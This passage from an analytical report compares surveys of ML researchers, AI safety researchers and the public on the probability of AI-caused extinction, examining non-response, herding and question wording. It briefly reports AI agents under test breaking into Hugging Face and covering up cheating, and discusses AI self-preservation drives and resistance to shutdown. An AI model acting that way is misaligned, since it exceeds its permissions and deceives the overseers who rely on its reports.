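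If the nine invented researchers all raised their odds by a quarter, their mean would rise by 2.1 points, the same as the real one. Evidence that produced this change would shift their log odds by about 0.22, less than a third of the shift calculated from the medians. This estimate is rough because it depends on how the answers are spread. It also assumes that everyone moved by the same amount, but a minority may have changed their answers a lot while most people didn't change theirs.

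Answers to another question suggest that a minority did change its view. AI Impacts asked what speed of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In December 2024, 34% chose faster than the current speed, 29% the same speed and 34% slower. The share who chose "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

Worry about specific dangers, however, didn't grow. The share who saw substantial or extreme cause for concern fell from 86% in 2023 to 83% in December 2024 for the spread of false information, and from 79% to 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. If news about AI had made most researchers much more afraid of it, these figures would probably have risen too, though they were already so high that they had limited room to rise.

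There is little sign that respondents copied one another's estimates. Newspapers widely reported the 5% median in January 2024, and if respondents had simply repeated it, the median would have stayed at 5%. The answers also remained far apart. In December 2024, a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, a 33-fold difference in odds.

### The researchers who didn't reply

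In 2023, people often said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which 83% of those invited did not answer. Critics objected that the claim was true only of those who responded. Scientific American similarly suggested that the next survey's results might lean towards an alarmist view.

Grace has replied to such criticism several times, partly by pointing out that the invitation was neutral and that only a small share of respondents were likely safety researchers. Grace and colleagues also compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. In its methodology FAQ, AI Impacts adds that the survey used four questions about outcomes like extinction, that everyone who finished it answered two of them, and that all four got similar answers.

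The similar medians show that the result doesn't depend on a single badly written question, but they can't show what people who never opened the survey would have said. Comparing response rates between groups helps more with that problem, but researchers of the same age, country, reputation and publication record may still differ in both their fear of AI and their willingness to fill in a survey about its future.

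Even a strong response bias would leave a large minority of worried researchers in the field. Suppose that 46% of the 2023 respondents, the middle of the range worked out above, gave 10% or more, and that researchers with such views were twice as likely to reply as the others. The true share among everyone invited would then be about 30%, and the median would probably be lower than 5%.

Non-response is a more serious problem for the change between the two surveys, because the change is so small. If 46% of the field would have answered 10% or more at both dates, and everyone was equally likely to reply in 2023, a small difference in willingness to reply in 2024 could have produced the whole rise. The overall response rate in 2024 was 10%. If 11.1% of the worried researchers and 9.1% of the others replied, 51% of respondents would have answered 10% or more, as they did, even if nobody had changed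 their mind. Nobody has shown that this happened. But the response rate fell by a third between the two surveys, and the researchers who stopped replying may have had different views from those who continued.

Some respondents may also have had no real estimate to give. When the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology said between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low, and some said nobody knew enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 1,489 of the 1,580 respondents, or 94%, gave a percentage for one of the extinction questions. If many people in the field think nobody knows enough to estimate the risk, quite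 a few of them must have given a number anyway, perhaps an easy one such as 5% or 10%.

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, since their employers publish less than they used to. It's hard to say whether this raises or lowers the survey's risk estimates, because people who believe AI is very dangerous may avoid these companies or may join them to work on safety. The effect on timing is clearer, since company staff use new models months before anyone else. As fewer of them are sampled, the survey will tend to pick up reactions to new evidence later.

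### An earlier survey that went back to the same people

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so differences between surveys may partly reflect who responded. The best way to rule this out is to question the same researchers again, which Baobao Zhang and colleagues tried in 2019. They surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors and also contacted people who had answered the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the forecasts.

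The researchers they contacted for the first time had similar expectations to the 2016 respondents, and the combined date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2060. Among the people who answered both times, however, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. This group was small and the change could easily have been chance, but there is no sign that its members had come to expect HLMI sooner. Because expectations had been fairly stable until then, a large change in later surveys is easier to believe.

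The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2% in the 2019 survey, compared with 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Grace calls the 2019 question similar but not identical to her own. A change of wording alone moved the median by five points in 2023, so these figures don't establish that worry dipped and then recovered.

The team's other report on the survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that 68% of respondents wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more, compared with 47% in the 2016 survey. It described safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Support has hardly grown since, reaching 69% in AI Impacts' 2022 survey and 72% in December 2024. If these figures are comparable, most of the change came before 2019, well before ChatGPT and the open letters. Researchers can want more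 safety research without believing that AI might kill everyone, and the median probability given for extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2022 as in 2016.

No similar follow-up exists for the years after ChatGPT. LEAP's computer scientists have so far answered the catastrophe question only once, and Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts had only one round.

### New data from autumn 2026

AI Impacts collected all its data before the AI agents' break-ins of summer 2026. A small survey that October, unconnected with AI Impacts, collected new data. On 7 November Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This is almost certainly the survey that the technology news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October,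 in which nearly 40% wanted to slow down and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt.

Cybernews questioned 103 people. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes them as researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints (papers released before peer review). That is a broader group than authors at six selective venues.

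Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that slightly more than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. With a sample of 103, the margin of error on that share is nearly ten points in either direction, so the result is compatible with the 51% from December 2024 and also with a fall of ten points or more. The question was also about catastrophe rather than extinction, and should get higher estimates because a catastrophe can be much less severe. If the summer's break-ins had made most researchers far more worried, the share would probably be well above half. It isn't, but a moderate rise is still possible given the small sample and the different question.

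Among respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, and only 9.7% (ten people) expected it to be extremely bad. Misuse by people was the most common choice for the main danger of the next ten years, at 37.9%.

Support for slowing down in the Cybernews survey was about 20 points higher than in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, where 34% of respondents preferred a slower pace. The gap is too large for sampling error, but some of it probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them. Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked what speed of progress would make people most optimistic.

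*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question and compared their replies with the existing answers from the 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The odds at the top of that range are about five times those at the bottom. Among researchers in December 2024, the odds differed by a factor of 33 across the middle half of answers alone. The models learned from much of the same text, so their close agreement gives some idea of what a survey might look like if the respondents were all repeating what they had read.

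Researchers can now read the 10% figure and repeat it. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligent AI, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He left out disempowerment. A median of 10% in the next AI Impacts survey could mean that researchers still hold the view they held in 2024, or that some are repeating a familiar number. AI Impacts could help separate these explanations by asking respondents whether they had already seen the earlier results.

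## Surveys of AI safety researchers

Critics who say that estimates of AI risk spread by imitation usually have AI safety researchers in mind, since many of them know each other and read the same forums. Of the four groups, safety researchers also have the weakest record of how their estimates changed over time. AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, but safety researchers have answered only a few small surveys, each with different wording and a different list of invitees.

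### Two surveys nine months apart

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at about a dozen organisations, and 75 (56%) replied. They published part of the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. One of the organisers gave the overall risk estimates separately in an online comment.

Respondents estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe due to AI", defined as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential, that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. For a catastrophe within the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%. When respondents imagined that people from effective altruism and related movements did no further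 work on AI safety, the median rose to 25%, so they seem to have thought that their own community's work would reduce the risk considerably. This group's estimates can therefore fall because its members think their research is going well.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, or had recently left OpenAI. He got 44 replies (38%). He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because of too little technical research on AI safety, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about ten points higher.

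Clarke and his colleagues counted catastrophes from misuse of AI and from wars that AI made worse, which Bensinger's second question mostly left out. Their median should therefore have been higher than Bensinger's, but it was a third as high. Both surveys went to people at MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the two university centres, and researchers' views are unlikely to have changed that much in nine months.

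Bensinger and one of the other survey's organisers discussed possible reasons for the difference. MIRI's staff are unusually pessimistic, and they made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. Those five gave a median of 70% on the second question. But when Bensinger removed them and everyone who hadn't named an employer, the median fell only to 26%. Bensinger also let people write any number, while the earlier survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. Some of his respondents knew that he considered the risk high.

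### The February 2026 survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit, runs an invitation-only meeting called the Summit on Existential Security. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

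The question doesn't mention AI. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, though not necessarily bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped it.

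| Survey | Replies | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Drastic loss of value from too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Drastic loss of value from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
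| February 2026 | 59 who agreed to publication | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

### Did the estimates rise?

The odds had tripled by 2026 if one starts from the 10% of August 2020, but had fallen by about a fifth if one starts from Bensinger's 30%. The odds in his survey were almost four times those in the August 2020 survey, a bigger difference than the supposed tripling over more than five years. These surveys therefore can't show whether safety researchers became more or less worried after ChatGPT. They do make an enormous rise unlikely, since some 2021 survey results for this group already had medians of 20% and 30%.

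The 50-year question from 2020 looks like the best match for the 2026 question because both have a deadline. The increase from 5% to 25% is 1.85 in log odds, but some of it would come from timing alone. In 2026 the median respondent thought there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033, so a deadline of 2100 excludes very little of the danger. Someone who in 2020 said 10% for all time and 5% for 50 years, and later came to expect AGI by 2033, would raise the 5% to nearly 10% without thinking AI any more dangerous. That change would account for 0.75 of the 1.85. Differences in who was invited, and a question that covers every cause of extinction, could account for much of the rest.

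Earlier CEA events don't supply a better baseline. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* announced a meeting of about 160 people but no survey of their risk estimates. Later that year Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, sent a survey to 54 safety experts before a smaller meeting and got 19 replies. They asked about hiring, funding and the field's relationship with effective altruism, and their summary gives no probability of catastrophe. Todd's (2024) account of the February 2024 summit, in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, is about the field's needs and gaps.

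Even an identical question would have reached a very different group in 2026. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. The other 60% had joined after Bensinger's survey, and their arrival alone could have moved the group's median.

In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the first question in his later survey. In that survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but that his prediction might also have been wrong from the start. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried other people were.

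### The dispute over the summit

After the organisers published the 2026 results, one commenter called the survey an "echo chamber". He said CEA had invited people partly because they shared a set of views common in effective altruism, and had given them memos by some of the most prominent people with those views. It then polled them and presented the results as what leaders and key thinkers in the field believe. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

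The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it. He agreed that some popular memos and some talks on the agenda had stressed the danger of people using AI to seize power, and that some attendees had answered after reading the memos. But he thought the critic exaggerated their influence. The organisers had recommended certain memos only at the start. They soon ranked memos by attendees' votes instead, and some of the recommended ones did poorly. He thought many people had probably answered before reading any memos, though he didn't have full data.

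Another commenter said the organiser had missed the point about selection. The commenter listed several camps that worry about existential risk but disagree with each other, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic ML researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of the listed camps were decently represented.

The memos are a more serious problem for the survey's questions about priorities than for its risk estimate. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled takeovers by humans, which the memos had argued for. A memo about dictators could also have raised the 25% risk estimate, but only if some respondents counted life under a permanent dictatorship as disempowerment.

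Selection affects the 25%, but it's hard to say in which direction. More people from MIRI would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it. CEA wrote in 2023 that the summit was not an attempt to gather the people doing the most valuable work in the field. The critic's complaint is more about selection than herding, since people invited because they already agree needn't have influenced each other.

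### How much safety researchers disagree

Herding should narrow the spread of answers over time. Among safety researchers in 2026, the odds at the 75th percentile were about six times those at the 25th. Among ML researchers in December 2024, they were 33 times as high, so safety researchers agree with each other much more. This difference may not come from herding, because people who put the risk at 1% rarely go to summits about it, so the safety researchers surveyed probably started with a narrower range of views.

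A fairer test compares safety researchers with their own earlier answers. Answers to the second question ranged from 2% or lower to at least 96% in Bensinger's 2021 survey, and from 5% to 95% in 2026. In odds, the highest answer was at least about 1,200 times the lowest in 2021, and about 360 times the lowest in 2026. This narrowing would be expected from herding, but each range depends on only two people, and the summit may have invited fewer sceptics.

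Field-wide results could also hide herding within organisations. On Bensinger's second question, the median answer was 70% at MIRI and 26% at OpenAI. Colleagues may have persuaded each other, or people may have applied to work where others already agreed with them. This is Manski's reflection problem on a small scale, and either explanation is compatible with a wide spread across the field.

Researchers who agree that the risk is high may still disagree about what would go wrong. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked respondents to assume that AI had caused a catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after a book by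 Nick Bostrom, a single hostile AI rapidly becomes able to dominate the world. This scenario had received far more attention than the other four, yet 69% of respondents said they had become less confident in it since their first year in the field. They weren't just repeating the most famous story about AI risk, though newer writers could have persuaded many of them to move away from it.

Interviews with 17 safety experts support the same conclusion. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reports more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected, although many of the experts still held them. He had told them to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others, which probably brought out disagreement that an ordinary survey would miss. A commenter on Bensinger's survey had proposed asking each person for two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and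 one that takes other people's opinions into account, and predicted that the second kind would vary less from person to person. The difference between the two estimates would measure deference fairly directly.

AE Studio came close to testing whether alignment researchers conform to their community when it asked them for their own views and for their guess at what the community believed. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted that the community did. Researchers eager to conform would have moved their answers towards what they thought everyone else believed, and on this question they evidently hadn't moved all the way. The mistake also suggests that the people who talk most about AGI arriving soon are not typical. An outsider who judges the field by its forum posts could easily make the same mistake.

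### What safety researchers know that others don't

Safety researchers may differ from other AI experts because they have read different things. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI experts, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One basic idea was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 33% said the same of the alignment problem.

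The people who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the averages for each profession.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
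| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The professions disagree much less about whether AIs will try to preserve themselves than about whether people could stop them. A report of an AI trying to resist shutdown would therefore resolve little of their disagreement, but a report of one succeeding might resolve more.

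The averages for safety researchers warrant particular caution. They are all multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example), so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also been on the same fellowship in Cambridge, where they presumably read many of the same things.

Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. This assumes that learning the concepts makes people more worried. The correlation would look the same if worry led people to read about safety, and most people who study an unusual danger closely probably do so because they already take it seriously. Both may be true. Either way, knowing the concepts affects how people interpret news. Someone who has read about instrumental convergence sees an AI agent that hides what it is doing as confirmation of an old prediction,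 while an engineer who has never heard of the concept may see only a bug. But the first person was also less surprised, which limits how much the news should change their estimate of the risk.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post got more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. Coxon also said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he was right about his colleagues, he made public a belief they already held.

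A day later Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, wrote that he "now believe[s] there is a meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". The word "now" implies that he had changed his mind. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano thought AI might soon fully automate AI research, which could produce more progress in six months than the past decade had. He also cited the summer's incidents as a sign that AI agents' misbehaviour was no longer theoretical.

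Christiano had been concerned about AI safety for years, and Chivers notes that he co-wrote an influential paper on it in 2016. Before he went to work for the US government in 2024, he gave a 15% chance of very advanced AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel called these timelines relatively modest in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. In November 2026 Christiano gave a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. That is more than twice the probability he had given for 2030, over a much shorter period, though the two forecasts may not refer to quite the same kind of AI.

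Christiano's view of the danger itself seems to have changed less. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano's most quoted figure is the "something like a coin flip" chance of an AI takeover given in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). It applies only if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, so it can't be compared with the summit's 25%, which allows for the possibility that they won't.

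Other forecasters who have published dates more than once also changed them at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected successive forecasts from about a dozen researchers and forecasters, some of them safety researchers, for when AI will do most mental work better and more cheaply than people. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved their dates later and only one moved them earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated their forecast moved it earlier again. The author connects the latest change with rapid progress at Anthropic.

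The group moved its forecast dates later in 2025, so its discussions don't always lead to greater alarm. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus also moved to later dates that year, so the change wasn't limited to a circle of friends. But the group's members read each other's forecasts, and the author admits he feels able to predict which way his own will move next, which the usual Bayesian assumptions rule out. Earlier dates also don't necessarily mean greater danger. In the 2026 summit survey, people who expected AGI sooner gave higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and differences in expected dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

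There is also direct evidence that some people in the field used to understate their worries. In the discussion of Bensinger's survey, one person recalled giving lower probabilities than he believed to people who might be put off by high ones. He gave his real estimate, 65%, in an anonymous survey in August 2020, but felt odd about it because he thought colleagues he respected would say 10%. Bensinger thought others kept quiet to avoid sounding like doomsday prophets or causing a panic. Another commenter doubted that this was common, because people who were hiding their worries should have given higher estimates when anonymous, yet earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates than Bensinger's.

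By February 2026, months before the agents' break-ins, at least a quarter of the summit respondents put the risk at 50% or more. Alarm as strong as September's was therefore common in the field before the events that seemed to cause it. It is more likely that most of those who spoke out had come to see the danger as closer and easier to talk about than that they had only just become convinced of it.

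Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes another reason many readers doubted the warnings: they suspected that AI companies talk about danger because they want an excuse to cut their enormous spending. That could explain warnings from executives, but it is a poor explanation for warnings from a researcher who resigns. The magazine's own disagreement is about how to interpret incidents such as the one in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the agents took nearly the same steps as they would in an attempted takeover, but without treating humans as obstacles or aiming for complete control. The magazine's writers, who claim no expertise in AI, accept that the agents broke rules and covered up cheating, but see little evidence that they acted of their own volition.

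## Polls of the public

Pollsters have asked the public about AI for years but have seldom repeated a question. According to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, comparable long-run data on public opinion about AI are rare because most surveys cover a single point in time. The few questions that pollsters have repeated measure quite different things.

### What a poll answer measures

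Pollsters sometimes ask how concerned people are that AI will end humanity, and sometimes ask how likely that is, with answers such as "somewhat likely". They also sometimes ask people to name the most likely causes of human extinction, from a list or from memory. They very rarely ask for a probability, which is what the other three groups usually gave.

Concern is the most common measure and the hardest to interpret. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that people who say they are concerned may mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. In April 2023 YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, while 25% said the same about an alien invasion. Only 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, even though that includes AI. In a Rethink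 Priorities poll later that month, 72% of Americans said that in their daily lives they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

Words for likelihood are also imprecise. In 2024 Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When pressed for a number, she said maybe 15%. The median ML researcher gives a lower number but might well call the same risk serious.

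### The same people, two formats

Asking for numerical answers also causes problems, as Karger's team found when it added a public survey to the 2022 forecasting tournament. The team recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100. It then asked the same people again, but first showed them eight or ten examples of events with known low probabilities and had them answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Karger gave the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

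| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The first answer about AI seemed sensible because it lay between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Karger initially thought the institute could have saved itself trouble by asking random people on the internet. The second answer was about 13 lower in log odds, though the participants had received no new information about AI in between. That drop was roughly 18 times the shift in the ML researchers' median between 2023 and December 2024.

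A likely explanation is that many people just want to say the risk is very small. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% looks very small, but less so to someone who has just read about events with a chance of one in several million. When the team later removed the lowest examples, several participants just picked the lowest number on offer. Karger wasn't sure whether these people had a poor sense of probability or only meant that they saw hardly any danger.

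The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating them by showing some people tiny probabilities written as percentages and others ordinary probabilities written as "1 in X", such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the whole team. As of 2024, the team hadn't tried the second format on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to probabilities and whose estimates might change less.

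Even when surveys ask for percentages, the public's answers vary a lot between surveys. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities got a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was around 1%. Expressed as odds, that median is almost nine times the 2% from Karger's survey. The level of the public's estimate therefore means very little. A change in it could still be meaningful if the format stayed fixed, but no pollster seems to have published two rounds of a numerical question about AI extinction, which leaves only repeated questions with answers in words.

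### Concern about the end of the human race

YouGov has the longest American poll series on extinction. It asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and the table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date | Concerned | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | 1,000 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
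| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | not given |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

YouGov used identical wording in its polls of 3 April and 20 November 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the late 2024 result and YouGov (2025) reports the last two, and both describe the question in the same terms. The earlier polls covered all adults and some later ones only adult citizens, which should make little difference.

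The order of questions doesn't seem to matter much either. The first poll had just asked people about an open letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had frightened them. In the second poll, YouGov moved the question about the letter to the end, listed eight other threats alongside AI, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The share who were concerned was the same.

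The net fall of three points between April 2023 and June 2025 was a fall of ten points followed by a rise of seven. The ten-point fall is too large to be explained by sampling error. The rise from March to June 2025 only just exceeds what sampling error could explain, since each poll has a margin of about four points, but another question in the same polls supports it. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. Fear for jobs probably didn't cause the rise, because the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

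The fall during 2024 is difficult to explain by shared evidence about AI, because AI kept improving. YouGov first asked the question within weeks of GPT-4's release and the open letter, when AI was receiving heavy news coverage, so the series probably began near a peak. Concern that rises and falls with news coverage would produce this pattern. People may also have become less worried because they had used chatbots for a year and nothing terrible had happened, though that is only weak evidence about more powerful systems. The public and the ML researchers moved in opposite directions. The researchers' median doubled between two AI Impacts surveys, which took place within weeks of YouGov's polls of November 2023 and late 2024.

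The series starts in April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how ChatGPT affected public opinion. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race in March 2026. That figure could easily be mistaken for a later point in the series, but the question was about "a technology" and didn't mention AI.

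### Unease about AI in daily life

The best American series with a baseline from before ChatGPT comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit polling organisation. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned.

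| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all of the change was a 14-point jump between 2022 and 2023. The latest poll had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the small movements since then could be chance. Americans as a whole seem to have reacted to AI once, around the time ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and their views have changed little since, even as AI kept improving.

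The national trend differs by age group. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, while among adults under 30 it is still rising and reached 55% in June 2026. Young adults are wary partly because they fear losing work to AI. Someone who expects AI to take her job but has never thought about extinction would answer "more concerned than excited", so the Pew series is at best indirect evidence of public views on catastrophic risk.

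Pew's question may also miss smaller changes. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, attitudes improved for two years before the share who saw more harm rose from 31% to nearly 40% within a year. This pattern resembles YouGov's series on extinction more than Pew's flat results. Although their questions differ, the Gallup and YouGov polls both suggest that the public became calmer after 2023 and then more worried again.

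### Naming AI as a threat

YouGov's British branch has the only series of polls on extinction that began well before ChatGPT. It shows people a list and asks them to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) reports that 5% of Britons chose robots or AI in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. By mid-2023 the share was 17%, and no other cause on the list had gained. In the meantime, ChatGPT had come out and British newspapers had heavily covered the May 2023 statement on extinction.

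The same poll asked respondents whether an event that wiped out humanity was likely in their lifetime. Between 9% and 11% said yes, no more than the year before, even though many more Britons had come to see AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction.

One answer can change without the other. Suppose a woman in 2022 puts the chance of extinction in her lifetime at 1% from nuclear war, 0.5% from climate change, 0.3% from a pandemic and 0.1% from AI, and picks the first three from the list. A year of alarming headlines raises her estimate for AI to 0.4%. AI now replaces pandemics in her top three, but her total has risen only from 1.9% to 2.2%, so she still says that extinction is unlikely. People's estimates for AI could therefore have risen, even fourfold as hers did, while the answer about lifetimes stayed flat, but it's unlikely that many people came to expect extinction in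 their lifetimes.

Because respondents could make only three choices, their answers also depend on what else they fear. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans the same question (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and 16% chose AI, including 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats. But 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for AI.

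Other surveys ask people to write down their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns for more attention to existential risks, asks roughly 300 American users of Prolific to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk from AI. Otto, who writes for the observatory, reports that 7% were aware in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in a fourth survey, probably from 2026. With samples this small, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The rise from 15% to 24% probably isn't, and the rise over the whole period certainly isn't. Otto calls the method rough, because some participants don't take the questions seriously, and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself.

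Unprompted mentions measure which risks come to mind, and news coverage can change that without changing anyone's estimate. Someone who has always thought AI might well destroy humanity, but who thinks first of war, climate and disease, will start to mention AI if he read about it that morning. Mentions could also rise because the subject has become respectable. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults for three likely causes in the summer of 2024, only 9% named AI, about half the share who had picked it from YouGov's list a year earlier. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it listed, or may worry that naming it looks silly.

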